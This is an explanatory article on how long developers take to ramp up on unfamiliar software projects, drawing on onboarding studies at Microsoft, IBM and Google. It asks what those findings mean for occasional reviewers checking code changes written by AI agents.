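# Ramp-up time for developers joining an unfamiliar software project

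## What is ramp-up, and why does it matter for reviewing the work of AI agents?

Ramp-up time is how long a developer who joins an existing software project takes to reach a stated benchmark, usually the typical output of the people already there. It ranges from weeks to years, partly because benchmarks differ. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2017), a study of Microsoft, used the productivity of existing employees as the benchmark. In *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (Ju, Sajnani and colleagues, 2021), also conducted at Microsoft, ten of the fifteen engineering managers interviewed looked for independence instead, meaning that the developer answers customers' questions, takes on complex features and contributes ideas. A newcomer, meaning anyone new to a project regardless of experience elsewhere, could plausibly meet one of these benchmarks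 long before the other.

Onboarding is what the organisation or community does to bring the newcomer in, such as training, mentoring and choosing suitable first tasks. Some writers, including Ju and colleagues, also use the word for the newcomer's own adjustment. The phrase "ramp-up problem" comes from Sim and Holt's *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (1998). They interviewed four developers and compared joining a team to moving to a new country for a job, with local customs and sometimes a new language to learn. Pradel was still using the phrase in 2016, in *Quantifying the ramp-up problem in software projects*.

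### One change, from task to acceptance

Suppose a customer of an accounting program reports that some exported invoices are a cent too low, and someone on the team writes this up as a task. This would be a small task at Microsoft, where a typical item on a team's task board should take one to four weeks, according to Ju and colleagues. A developer picks it up and searches the codebase, which is all the project's source code, for the cause. The developer finds a line that rounds half a cent down, changes it to round up, and runs the project's automatic tests. The tests pass, and the developer records the change as a commit, which the Microsoft studies call a "check-in".

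To get the commit into the program that customers use, the developer opens a pull request, which puts the change up for review before it joins the main code. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change and can approve it or send it back with questions. The reviewer can also do nothing. One developer whom Ju and colleagues interviewed got stuck on a feature because other teams would not review pull requests. The change finally goes to a maintainer, who has lasting responsibility for the project and the right to accept changes. In a small project, the reviewer and the maintainer are often the same person.

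The new line in the invoice change is arithmetically correct, but the old rounding may have been deliberate, perhaps because a tax office requires it, and the reviewer can't learn that from the pull request. The invoice example is invented, but developers do encounter this kind of situation. For *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape* (2010), Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues interviewed 18 developers and team leaders at IBM. One of them had been working on a bug report when a colleague explained that the bug was intentional. The team had built the feature that way to comply with a standard.

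This kind of knowledge is called project context. It is specific to one project and includes the project's structure, conventions and history, the reasons for past decisions, and who knows what. Some of it is written down in documents, code comments or old bug reports. The unwritten part is tacit knowledge, which a newcomer mostly gets by asking a colleague who remembers or by making a change that breaks something.

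### Four kinds of newness

A developer can be new in several ways. A graduate in a first job is new to the profession and may never have changed a program that other people depend on. An experienced developer who changes employer is new to the organisation and does not know who approves what or where anything is. Someone who transfers from another team in the same company knows all that but is new to the project. A developer can also be new to one part of the code, which happens even to long-standing members when they first work on code that someone else has always maintained.

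Developers on a large project never quite stop being new to some part of the code. When Ju and colleagues asked managers how they assign tasks, a common approach was to let newcomers become expert in one domain before moving into others. For months, these developers are therefore established in one area of the codebase while still new to the next.

Many studies of ramp-up mix these conditions. Rastogi and colleagues describe new hires at Microsoft who range from fresh graduates to professionals with several years of experience. Of the 32 developers Ju and colleagues interviewed, 21 had just joined Microsoft and 11 had moved from another team inside it, so about two thirds were learning a company and a project at the same time. An average over such a group includes time spent learning the company or the trade, and that time can't be subtracted using the average alone.

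Dagenais and colleagues ran into this directly. They point out that earlier studies of project newcomers had followed junior people in their first software jobs, whose troubles had much to do with corporate culture and the difference between university and industry. They learned from their first four interviews that people new to IBM talked about the organisation and hardly about the project, so they then looked for experienced developers who had recently joined a project at least six months old. Four of the 18 people in their final table still had no previous time at IBM, so the study does not fully separate joining a project from joining a company. Its focus on experienced developers makes it one of the more useful studies for thinking about skilled reviewers, but interviews record what people remember finding hard, not how many weeks each difficulty took.

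A skilled reviewer on an unfamiliar project is new to the project, to the parts of the code that the change touches and, if they come from outside, to the organisation. Because they already know the profession, ramp-up times from samples that mix novices with experienced developers probably overstate how much they have to learn. But those times may also understate how long they need, because the newcomers in these studies worked on the project every day and had colleagues to question and meetings to attend, while someone who reviews its code four times a year has none of that.

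### Brooks's law

The best-known claim about newcomers slowing a project is older than any of these studies. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book of essays on managing large software projects, Brooks (1975) wrote, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He prefaced this with "oversimplifying outrageously", a qualification that people who quote him tend to leave out.

Brooks's argument starts with the man-month, the work one person does in one month. Managers plan in man-months as though people and months were interchangeable, so that twelve people working for one month equal one person working for twelve. Brooks objected that this holds only when the workers have no need to communicate. When they do, adding people creates extra work in training and in communication among the trained workers. Brooks writes that each worker has to learn the technology, the project's goals,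 the general approach and the work plan. According to Anderson's (2000) lecture slides on the book, training effort rises at worst in proportion to the number of people, while communication effort rises with the number of pairs if everyone must deal with everyone else. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* people, so three people form 3 pairs, five form 10, and ten form 45.

In Brooks's worked example, three people have four months for a job estimated at twelve man-months, with a milestone at the end of each month. They reach the first milestone after two months instead of one. If the estimate was wrong only for that first part, nine man-months of work remain, with two months to do them in. That would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the original three then spends a month training them, which takes up three man-months that nobody had planned for. The other two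 get two man-months of work done, leaving seven for five people to do in the last month. In practice more than seven remain, because work that was divided among three people must now be divided among five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. Brooks concludes that the product is just as late as if the manager had added no one.

Training alone does not quite support Brooks's conclusion. If the two newcomers had been useful from their first day, five people would have finished the nine man-months of work about 3.8 months into the project. With the month of training, they finish at 4.4 months, while the original three would finish at 5 months on their own. Training therefore removes half the benefit of adding people, and redividing the work and doing extra testing would have to take another three man-months to remove the rest. The conclusion also depends on a close deadline,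 because in another year on the project the two newcomers would do many times more work than their training took.

An occasional reviewer, someone who judges work on a project at intervals but does not otherwise work on it, never gets that year. On Brooks's figures, training each newcomer takes one and a half man-months, made up of the newcomer's own month and half of the trainer's. A reviewer who comes in for two days every quarter would need about four years to put in that much time. Brooks assumed the month only for the sake of example, but even if training took a week, the reviewer would need about a year to match it. Communication is a smaller burden, since a reviewer who deals with a single maintainer adds only one pair of people who need to talk, rather than a pair for every member of the team. Still, every question the reviewer asks takes up some of the maintainer's day.

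### When an agent writes the change

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task, such as changing code and running tests, with little human direction. In the invoice example, an agent could do everything from finding the line to opening the pull request. The evaluation organisation METR tracks agents' progress by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubles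 every four months on METR's original plot, and that the update added tasks that would take people far longer.

By May 2026 METR had added the model Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, which suggests that the best agents had reached about that length. Sixteen hours is two working days of human effort, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time barely changed, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the low end, a 16-hour horizon would be about seven hours, still most of a working day.

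Two details of how METR measures time horizons matter for reviewing agents' work. METR times its tasks on skilled people with little or no prior context, and suggests thinking of them as new hires or freelance contractors. The hours in a time horizon are therefore newcomers' hours, and someone who already knew the project might need fewer. Unlike much real work, the tasks are also self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the scoring was holistic rather than algorithmic. The November results were similar. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. For now, then, human review has the most to offer on things that automatic tests miss, such as the reason behind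 an odd rounding rule.

Usually a newcomer writes the code and an established member reviews it, so the reviewer can supply any project context the author lacks. An agent starts with whatever context is in its instructions and the codebase. If an occasional reviewer checks its work, that person may lack the missing context too. For example, invoices with the wrong rounding could go out because the tests passed and the change looked reasonable to both the agent and the reviewer, neither of whom knew the project's history.

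On one simple view, an occasional reviewer has to go through all of ramp-up. Any piece of project context might matter for a given change, and nobody can tell beforehand which will, so only someone who knows what a maintainer knows can judge the change properly. If that is right, occasional review is close to useless unless the reviewer used to work on the project, because no one will spend months preparing for two days of reviewing.

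The opposite answer is that a reviewer needs only the change and the task it was meant to complete. A skilled developer can read the changed lines, run the tests and compare the result with the request. On this view, ramp-up is a problem for people who write code, and reviewers have little to learn from the research on it.

Both answers have some merit. Most ramp-up studies measure people who write code full time, and much of what those people learn, such as the team's planning cycle, may not help anyone judge a rounding rule. But the IBM developer with the intentional bug had the code and the bug report and still needed a colleague to tell him there was nothing to fix.

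The two answers also predict different gaps between reviewers who know a codebase and equally skilled outsiders. If a reviewer needs the whole ramp-up, those who know the codebase should review changes far better across most kinds of defect, and outsiders should catch up only as slowly as newcomers reach full output. If the change is enough, the gap should be small from the start. A gap that is wide for some defects and negligible for others would count against both answers. It would then be worth studying which pieces of context close the gap and how long a reviewer remembers them between visits.

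## How long does a newcomer take to become fully productive?

Estimates of ramp-up time run from about a month to more than three years, depending on what people count. A developer may make as many commits as everyone else within a few months but not get the most important work until years later.

### Counting tasks and weighing them

*Developer Fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010) examines how new developers become fluent in existing projects. Outsourcing and offshoring were bringing in many such developers at once, which lowered productivity and delayed the work. Zhou and Mockus conducted interviews in ten projects and analysed the change records of four, three small or medium-sized and one large.

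Zhou and Mockus found that the number of tasks a developer completed per month rose with time on the project, then levelled off within a few months in the small and medium projects and after up to 12 months in the large one. But when they adjusted for task difficulty, productivity was still rising at the end of the three years they measured.

The two results are compatible if people get harder work as they improve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer completes eight tasks a month after half a year and still completes eight after two and a half years, but the later tasks are 1.5 times as hard. Adjusted for difficulty, the developer's monthly output has risen from 8 to 12. Task counts should stay roughly flat on any team that keeps giving people as much work as they can handle.

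Zhou and Mockus also looked at how central each task was to the project, judged by its importance to customers, to the whole system, to the team and to future work. Centrality rose roughly linearly over the three years. The rise presumably reflects both skill and trust, since somebody has to decide that a developer is ready for a change that every customer will notice. An occasional reviewer gets no such gradual introduction, because an agent's pull request may touch the project's most central code on the reviewer's first day.

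If developers' productivity keeps rising, there is no definite point at which a newcomer becomes "fully productive", and ramp-up time depends on whom the newcomer has to match. If output depended only on time spent on the project, a newcomer would match the median member after working there as long as that member has. That could be five years on a stable team and one year on a team with high turnover, even though newcomers learn equally fast on both. A short ramp-up time can therefore be a sign that the established members are fairly new themselves.

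### Commits first, files last

In a 2015 study subtitled *Tug of War of Aids and Impediments*, Rastogi and colleagues measured how long new hires at Microsoft took to reach the median output of existing employees. They used records from eight product groups, including Windows, Office and Bing, for releases between 2009 and 2014. New hires made up 14 to 49 per cent of the developers in these groups. The researchers measured output by the number of commits, lines changed and files changed. They counted only commits to the main or shippable version of the code, to leave out practice changes.

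New hires caught up first on commits, then on lines and last on files. The researchers attribute this order to the broader understanding of a task that changing several files takes. They obscured the absolute times for confidentiality, so the study gives only relative times, not months. With the longest group median set to 100, the groups' medians were 32 to 45 for commits, 45 to 81 for lines and 68 to 100 for files. In every group, catching up on files took between one and a half and about three times as long as catching up on commits.

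Among these measures, the number of files changed probably comes closest to capturing what a reviewer needs to know, because judging a change often requires knowing which other parts of the code depend on it. It is still a crude proxy, because renaming one function can change two hundred files and require almost no understanding of any of them.

Experienced hires were no faster than entry-level developers. Their median time to first commit was about 20 per cent longer. The two groups differed by only about 5 per cent in how long they took to catch up on commits, but experienced hires took about 22 per cent longer to catch up on files. Perhaps most of what a newcomer learns is so specific to the project that experience elsewhere hardly helps. But experienced hires may also get different work. Green and Jaspan, who study developer productivity at Google, note that companies typically assign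 different tasks to developers early in their careers. Rastogi's team compared everyone in a product group with the same median, so a senior hire who spent the first month discussing a design and made few commits could appear slow to catch up.

The Microsoft figures give no evidence that already knowing the profession saves much time, so a skilled reviewer may have as much to learn as the average newcomer.

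An early first commit barely predicted early ramp-up. Rastogi and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the time to a new hire's first commit and the further time they needed to catch up, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means no relationship. Across eight groups and three measures, the 24 correlations ran from −0.52 to +0.13, and 21 were zero or negative. A negative value means that people who took longer to make their first commit tended to need less time afterwards. That makes sense if they had spent the earlier weeks learning the code, which someone who commits in the first week still has to do.

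The researchers also surveyed 1,189 developers who had been at Microsoft for 6 to 13 months, and received 411 complete answers. Of the 405 people counted on the question about documentation, 267 said that a lack of it delays the first commit, 63 saw no effect or had no opinion, and 75 said that a lack of it makes the first commit come sooner. Some of the 75 may have misread the question, which asked whether a *lack* of documentation *increases* the delay, since it is hard to see why missing documentation would help. The majority is large enough that such mistakes would not change the overall result. In most product groups, respondents also said that having a mentor, asking questions, and already knowing the programming languages and tools shorten ramp-up. These are opinions about causes, and the survey did not compare developers with and without mentors.

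In all seven groups with survey responses, the most common view was that preparatory tasks, such as reviewing code, delay the first commit. They naturally do, because they take time away from writing code. But reading changes is also a way to learn a codebase and may be the best preparation for a reviewer, a benefit that commit-based measures don't capture.

The study's benchmark is also flawed because the researchers counted people who had transferred from elsewhere in Microsoft as existing employees, so some of the "established" developers were themselves new to the project. This probably lowered the benchmark for new hires. Luck can also affect the result if reaching the median once is enough. An established developer whose output each month was equally likely to be above or below the median would take two months on average to "ramp up" if counted as a newcomer.

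### Measures that work only for groups

Google's researchers wanted to compare training programmes, so they needed a measure that would show whether one group of newcomers had ramped up faster than another. They started from the newcomers' own judgement, using a survey in which more than 3,000 engineers rated how ramped up they felt on 17 key engineering tasks. They compared the ratings with three candidate measures taken from the logs of Google's developer tools. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* (He, Shen and Zhang, 2023) reports the findings, and *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time* describes the method. The latter is by DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' productivity.

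Two of the measures, normalised active coding time per line of code and the normalised number of lines submitted, agreed with engineers' self-ratings. As engineers spent longer at Google, they coded faster, submitted more lines and rated themselves as more ramped up. This agreement supports the measures, but less strongly than it may seem if it rests only on the shared trend, because things can change together over time without being otherwise related.

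The researchers warn that both measures are far too erratic to assess an individual and should be used only to evaluate a training programme across a group. This is mainly because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose individual results have a standard deviation of 20 weeks. The average of *n* people then has a standard error of 20/√*n* weeks, which is one week for a group of 400. A three-week difference would be easy to see between two such groups but meaningless between two colleagues.

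With these measures, Google found that engineers who joined remotely at the beginning of the pandemic took three to six weeks longer to ramp up. This difference between groups does not measure how long the whole process takes. The pandemic also changed much else, including colleagues' availability and people's circumstances at home. But the Microsoft evidence also suggests that distance is a disadvantage. Rastogi and colleagues found in their 2017 study that, initially, new hires close to the core development team did better than those further away, and former interns did better than other hires. Both advantages shrank during ramp-up but did not disappear. An occasional reviewer will often be remote and, unless they used to work on the project, will lack both.

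Google also asked new engineers what had held them back. The top three answers were learning a new technology, poor or missing documentation, and finding people with the right expertise.

The three main studies measure such different things that their results can't be averaged:

| Study | Setting | Measure | Duration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Mockus (2010) | Interviews in ten projects; change records from four | Tasks per month, raw and adjusted for difficulty | Raw count levels off within a few months, or up to 12 in the large project; adjusted output still rising after three years | Only one large project |
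| Rastogi and colleagues (2015) | Eight Microsoft product groups; 411 survey answers | Time to reach existing employees' median commits, lines and files | Absolute times confidential; files took 1.5 to 3 times as long as commits | Benchmark includes recent transfers; only commits count as work |
| He and colleagues (2023) | New engineers at Google; more than 3,000 in the validation survey | Coding time per line and lines submitted, checked against self-ratings | Remote joining added three to six weeks | Pandemic changed more than onboarding; measures too noisy for individuals |

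### How output counts mislead

Commit counts can make ramp-up look too short because newcomers often start with easy tasks. A newcomer who fixes ten spelling mistakes in the first month may make more commits than a colleague who spends the month on two difficult bugs. A developer's count can even fall as they move on to harder work. Adjusting for difficulty helps, but the result then depends on how accurate the difficulty estimates are.

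When slower newcomers leave a project, average productivity rises even if nobody has improved. Suppose five newcomers complete four tasks a month and five complete eight, for an average of six. If the slower five leave within a year, the average rises to eight. A study can avoid this by following the same people throughout, but then it describes only those who stayed. Some newcomers never become fully productive. *Congestion in Onboarding Workers and Sticky R and D* (2023) used records from GitHub, a platform where many open source projects keep their code, to follow developers over time. When many juniors joined a project at once, each was less likely to become a productive senior member. An average ramp-up time calculated only from the juniors who became productive would not show this effect.

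Release cycles also matter. In a survey by Rastogi's team, developers said that joining just after a release lengthens ramp-up because there is little code to write. In one product group, the most common answer was that joining shortly before a release strongly delays the first commit. Two equally able people could therefore have quite different ramp-up times because they joined at different points in the release cycle. Comparing a newcomer's output with that of established members in the same weeks, rather than with a yearly average, would remove some of this effect.

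Output also changes for reasons unrelated to how well a developer knows a project. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft measures productivity across tens of thousands of developers. During the first two months of mandatory remote work in 2020, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20 per cent, while 78 per cent of developers reported feeling burned out. On snow days in Seattle, output drops by about 18 per cent. Writing new code takes up only about 15 per cent of an average developer's day, or 25 to 30 per cent including testing and debugging, and a commit count misses other work such as reviewing.

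Output counts still have some value because they are easy to collect, consistent, and independent of anyone's memory. But they measure how soon someone produces a normal amount of code, and a person can do that in one part of a codebase while knowing very little about the rest.

### Where "three to six months" comes from

In *Running your engineering onboarding program*, the engineering manager Will Larson writes that most companies say a new engineer needs three to six months. He adds that engineering leaders generally believe it takes longer but know it would be impolitic to say so. In his view, they also know that their most valuable engineers are still becoming more productive after years at the company. Zhou and Mockus likewise found that developers' productivity was still rising after years when they adjusted for the difficulty of tasks.

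In one small study, developers and testers said they had taken two to six months to feel like a productive part of their team. Buchan, MacDonell and Yang (2019), in *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development*, interviewed eleven people from eight organisations in Auckland, most of which had 20 to 100 employees. They concluded that an organisation can expect to support a newcomer for around three months.

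The interviewees meant different things by being onboarded. One experienced developer felt confident after a month but needed another month to have full control of the work. After four months, a graduate could finish tasks alone but was still confused by some of the team's process and did not feel part of the team. Five of the eleven were recent graduates, and inexperienced people generally reported needing at least a month more than experienced ones. This does not necessarily contradict the Microsoft finding on experience, because feeling productive is different from reaching a median number of commits.

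Larger samples exist, but vendors collected them. A co-founder of Swimm, a start-up that makes a tool for developers, reported on HackerNoon a survey of more than 80 engineers and engineering managers. Most gave a range of three to nine months, and at a significant share of the companies it took a full year. The post defines full ramp-up as the point where a newcomer's value to the company levels off, and suggests managers' gut feeling as one way to measure ramp-up. Zhou and Mockus found no leveling off within three years after adjusting for difficulty, so respondents may have been estimating the timing of a plateau that does not occur.

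Jellyfish's *The Case for Making Ramp Time a Top Priority* says that engineers take three to four weeks to start delivering value and often six months or more to ramp up fully. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, gives no data for either figure. In an academic paper, Ju and colleagues write that onboarding could take over six months, even for developers from within the company, but they cite earlier work for this and did not measure it themselves.

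The figure of three to six months is thus mostly an estimate from memory that has been repeated so often that it sounds like a measurement. It is compatible with Zhou and Mockus's results as a rough guide to when a newcomer completes a normal number of tasks on a small or medium project. It is probably too short for their large project, and much too short for difficult work.

### The tenth pull request

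Companies have recently begun to track the date of a newcomer's tenth pull request as a milestone, since they can get it from their records. In 2025, DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* analysed new hires at six multinational companies. Those who used AI tools daily reached the milestone in 49 days, while those who used none took 91. DX's *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (2026) covered 400 companies between October 2025 and February 2026. Daily AI users in that sample took 33 days on average, down from 39 in the last quarter of 2025.

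The time to a tenth pull request, now about a month, seems to reflect mainly how often developers submit changes, and very little of it can be time spent catching up. The milestone doesn't compare newcomers with established colleagues, but DX's 2025 figures allow a comparison with the newcomers' own later pace. After the initial onboarding phase, daily AI users shipped 1.3 changes a week and non-users 0.65. If each change is one pull request, someone working at that pace from the first day would reach the tenth after about 54 days with AI and 108 without. Newcomers actually got there slightly sooner, after 49 and 91 days, perhaps because their first tasks were small.

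Microsoft uses the same milestone and aims for a first pull request within seven days and a tenth within the following few weeks. Houck and colleagues report that, by the tenth, they have a better than 50 per cent chance of predicting a developer's coding output patterns over the next two years. That would be about as good as guessing if there were only two possible patterns, but remarkable if there were ten. Even a good prediction would not show that the developer had finished learning, because someone who submits many small changes in the first month may keep doing so.

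An organisation of about 4,000 developers at Microsoft also deliberately tried to shorten the time to a first pull request by giving some new hires a trivial first task. Their first pull request came 30 per cent sooner, and they made 23 per cent more pull requests over their first twelve months than the control group. Houck and colleagues attribute the increase to what a first pull request requires, such as setting up an environment and learning the team's tools and language. This seems plausible, and it need not conflict with the weak correlations from 2015. Those came from comparing people who happened to commit early with people who happened to commit late, whereas here the organisation changed the timing itself. But new hires who start with a tiny pull request may also learn to divide their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the count without adding any work. Houck and colleagues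 warn elsewhere in the paper that more pull requests do not necessarily mean more value.

DX also cautions that its 2026 figure, the time to the tenth pull request, is a narrow measure that does not capture quality, rework or how well new hires understand the systems they change. The gap between output and understanding may be widening. In a separate DX study of more than 20,000 developers, new hires who used AI daily outpaced, by as much as 55 per cent, longer-serving colleagues who used it less. Measured by output, those new hires had more than completed their ramp-up. But one of the slower colleagues would still be a better reviewer for a change to an invoice-rounding rule, because they might remember why the rule was there.

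## What does a newcomer have to learn?

Researchers have mostly studied project context by asking people who recently joined a project. Dagenais and colleagues interviewed 18 people at IBM, nearly all of whom had joined their project within the previous year. Each worked on a different project, in teams of 4 to 80 developers. Before an hour-long phone interview, each person drew a sketch of the project that could introduce a similarly skilled developer to the job.

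Eleven people drew the project's architecture, meaning its main components and how they fit together. Only two drew the low-level design, which is how a component works internally, and only one drew the reasons behind the code. In the interviews, though, 14 people described low-level design as important, and eight said the same of the reasons behind the code. The researchers warn against treating these counts as frequencies because their questions changed during the study. Still, the contrast suggests that people introducing a project tend to leave out what newcomers then struggle to work out.

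### How the code works

Suppose the accounting program's architecture includes one component that calculates invoices and another that exports them. In its low-level design, the first component rounds each line of an invoice before adding up the total. Its runtime behaviour is what it does when it runs, such as exporting an invoice before applying a late discount.

The IBM newcomers wanted to understand the architecture mainly to get a broader view, since their tasks rarely affected it. Without that view, they had trouble telling where a task belonged in the product and whether a change fitted the existing structure. A colleague usually presented an overview within the first few days, but newcomers understood it only after asking questions, attending technical meetings and experimenting.

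Newcomers had more trouble with low-level design and runtime behaviour. Dagenais and colleagues found that this was the only knowledge about the product itself that was generally crucial to settling in. Most newcomers' tasks involved it, and they needed it to tell whether a change was correct and what else the change would affect, which reviewers also have to judge. Yet teams often documented it least, and sometimes lacked even a simple overview. Newcomers spent a lot of time asking technical questions, looking for similar code and using trial and error. Those who found a description of the low-level design valued it even when it was out of date.

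Some of the IBM newcomers had to ask colleagues where a particular function was used. A developer can normally find this with a search tool, but the newcomers' team worked on only part of a larger product, and they didn't know which components outside that part depended on their work. An AI agent that can search only that team's code would presumably miss those components too.

### Why the code is the way it is

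Newcomers tried to find out why code was written the way it was when they had to fix a bug or change old code whose developers had left. Some, like the developer with the intentional bug, learned the reasons from colleagues. Others worked them out by reading closed bug reports next to the changes that had fixed the bugs. This worked well in teams with strict rules for recording issues, but badly where the only explanation was "Bug Fixed".

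The reasons behind code are especially hard to learn because a newcomer may not realise there is anything to ask about. Yates, Power and Buckley (2019), in *Characterizing the transfer of program comprehension in onboarding*, recorded twelve sessions at eight organisations in which an expert talked newcomers through unfamiliar code. They interviewed many of the newcomers two to four months later. One had noticed that the expert had written code by hand to generate certain identifiers, although a library of ready-made code already had a function for this. The newcomer assumed the expert had overlooked it, used the library function, and later got errors that made no sense. The expert had run into the same errors, found that the function was incompatible with the project's database, and so written the code by hand. A reviewer who didn't know this would probably have approved the newcomer's version,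 since replacing handwritten code with a standard function is normally an improvement.

The newcomers in these sessions had about ten years of programming experience on average. They could work out much of the code themselves and thought the expert's time was better spent on unusually complex code. They also often asked why the code was the way it was, which fits the idea that a skilled reviewer mainly lacks the reasons behind the code. However, opinions on line-by-line explanation were less clear than the interviews suggested. In a later questionnaire by Yates and colleagues, six of the 14 respondents agreed that an expert should go through every line, and two disagreed. The systems were also small, at most 28,000 lines of code, so a patient newcomer could have read one in full.

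The experts also explained what was changing. They pointed out temporary fixes, code that no longer ran, and places where an old convention survived beside the new one. No newcomer singled out this information as useful, so the evidence for its value is largely the experts' judgement. But it seems important for reviewing. If a project still contains a way of writing to a log that the team has abandoned, an agent may copy it, and a reviewer who sees it elsewhere in the code may conclude that it is correct.

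### Domain and technologies

The subject domain is the field the software serves, such as tax and accounting. The IBM newcomers could usually do their tasks without fully understanding the domain, but those new to it said that learning more made them confident they were working properly. They read documentation and searched for learning material but did not always find what they needed.

Ignorance of the domain might even have advantages, because an outsider may question things that experts take for granted. Mehrotra and Berry, in *Role of Domain Ignorance in Software Development*, tested a version of this idea on 14 of the IBM interview transcripts. They checked whether newcomers settled in better when they started with tasks that managers, in an earlier survey, had thought ignorance would help. They found "very marginal" support for this. The managers also thought that domain ignorance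 helps people inspect requirements and test plans but hinders them in inspecting code.

All 18 IBM participants mentioned the technologies they used, such as programming languages and libraries, but they generally learned them without much difficulty from manuals, tutorials and examples. Only one reported needing a course. New engineers at Google, however, named learning a new technology among their top three obstacles. The findings may differ partly because the studies counted different things as technologies. In the IBM study, Dagenais and colleagues put development tools in a separate category, and newcomers had trouble with tools that only one team used.

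### Tools, process and people

Before changing anything, a developer needs a working environment: the programs, settings and access rights needed to build, run and test the product. The IBM newcomers waited between one week and two months for one. Some were waiting for credentials or permission to buy software, while others followed badly outdated instructions or struggled with the configuration. One developer lost about a week and called the process "confusing, but not difficult". Newcomers had much less trouble when they had a colleague's guidance, current instructions or a machine with the tools already installed.

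Newcomers learned their team's work process mostly by taking part in it. They had to know what stage the team had reached, because a change that is harmless early in a development cycle can be risky just before a release. One developer learned this gradually and thought a half-hour explanation at the start would have been easier. On one project, the procedure for a single task was more complicated because the testing tools, the issue tracker and the code reviewer all depended on which part of the product a developer was changing.

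Newcomers also had to learn how senior their colleagues were, which components they looked after, and which technical fields they understood. One participant described losing an hour by asking a Java expert about the project's architecture. Five participants learned about their colleagues' roles in their first team meetings, partly by noticing who answered which questions. On products built by several teams, newcomers also had to find out which team owned each component and whose code relied on theirs.

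Newcomers who spoke to colleagues in person or by phone reported several times that they got useful information they hadn't asked for. A reviewer who sends one written question and gets one written answer is at a disadvantage, because they have to know what to ask.

### Why early explanations do not stick

The IBM interviews suggest that if a team explained everything in the first week, much of the explanation would be wasted. One developer said that someone might have explained the architecture very well on the first day, but that the word "services" meant nothing until the developer had seen the specific code it referred to. The same talk would have been more useful a week or two later. Another developer attended many architecture meetings early on and could watch the recordings afterwards, but by the time this developer knew what to ask, some of the people who could have answered had moved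 to another project.

Dagenais and colleagues use three factors to explain how newcomers settle in: early experimentation, internalising structures and cultures, and progress validation. Early experimentation means trying small changes to the real product as soon as possible. Half of the participants said that something like being able to build and run the program helped them most, because they could then change things and see what happened. This stage rarely lasted more than two weeks. It gave newcomers questions to ask and a context for understanding the answers.

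Internalising structures and cultures takes much longer. It means absorbing how the product, the team and the organisation work, including what nobody has written down. It doesn't require knowing everything. One participant claimed to know "maybe five percent of the product" but knew where to look when a bug came in and where to put a new feature. This is encouraging for anyone who has to judge changes without mastering a whole codebase, but the participant had learned how the product worked overall by working on it. A reviewer who only read five per cent of the code might not gain the same understanding.

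Progress validation means regularly checking that a newcomer is on the right track, through colleagues' feedback or the newcomer's own checks. Newcomers in teams that did little of this typically stayed stuck for a few hours to a few days, and some missed important information because they didn't know it existed. Daily meetings limited these delays to about a day. Code reviewers also helped by confirming that a change was right and pointing out useful code elsewhere in the product. But one newcomer had to redo a lot of work because reviewers would accept only code that resembled what they had in mind, although the newcomer believed the two solutions were equivalent.

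Some developers were exceptions to the rule that experimenting comes first. One knew neither the problem domain nor the style of programming and needed a course before attempting anything. Another benefited from reading the documentation first because it covered both the overall structure and the details, with examples. Sim and Holt had found that the three newcomers who began with details did better than the one who tried to understand the architecture first. At IBM, the newcomers who started well got a brief overview and then a small, detailed task such as fixing a simple bug. The two findings are compatible if the overview is short, but Sim and Holt compared only three people with one, which is too few to settle much.

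Early experimentation did not by itself ensure that a newcomer settled in. As evidence that newcomers can contribute quickly, Dagenais and colleagues cite participant 11, who committed a bug fix on the first day, and participant 14, who submitted one in the first week. Mehrotra and Berry later obtained the original researchers' judgement of how well each of the study's 14 newcomers had settled in. Four, including participants 11 and 14, had been unsuccessful. The two papers appear to use the same numbering, since both describe participant 6 as struggling with critical work. If so, both newcomers cited for a fast start were ultimately unsuccessful. Participant 11's team did little to check on progress, and participant 14 never met any colleagues in person. This agrees with the Microsoft data, in which an early first commit barely predicted early ramp-up.

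### New to the job or new to the project

The best-known observations of newcomers at Microsoft are in *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*. Begel and Simon watched eight recent graduates for a total of 85 hours during their first six months. The graduates could program, write design specifications and persist with a problem, but they got stuck in five areas: communication, collaboration, technical matters, cognition and orientation. In a chapter of *Making Software* (Oram and Wilson, 2010), orientation means engaging with a large codebase and an existing team.

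Some of these difficulties came from being new to professional work. *Expect Less, Get More?* (Brooker, 2012) quotes Begel and Simon as saying that all the graduates believed they had to do everything themselves to look good to their manager. They therefore waited too long to ask for help and tried to hide gaps in what they thought they should already know. Even the three of the eight who had doctorates believed this. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, remembers feeling the same pressure after completing a PhD.

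Other difficulties would also affect experienced newcomers. *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), notes on a talk by Begel, lists trouble with large, old codebases, unfamiliar tools and reproducing bugs. A single task could involve both kinds of difficulty. *Making Software* describes a new developer, Vadim, who could not reproduce a bug. A colleague saw that the report was ambiguous, helped Vadim write to its author, and then looked up the author, who turned out to be in the same building. An experienced newcomer might have spotted the ambiguity without help, but someone from outside the organisation would still have had trouble finding the right person.

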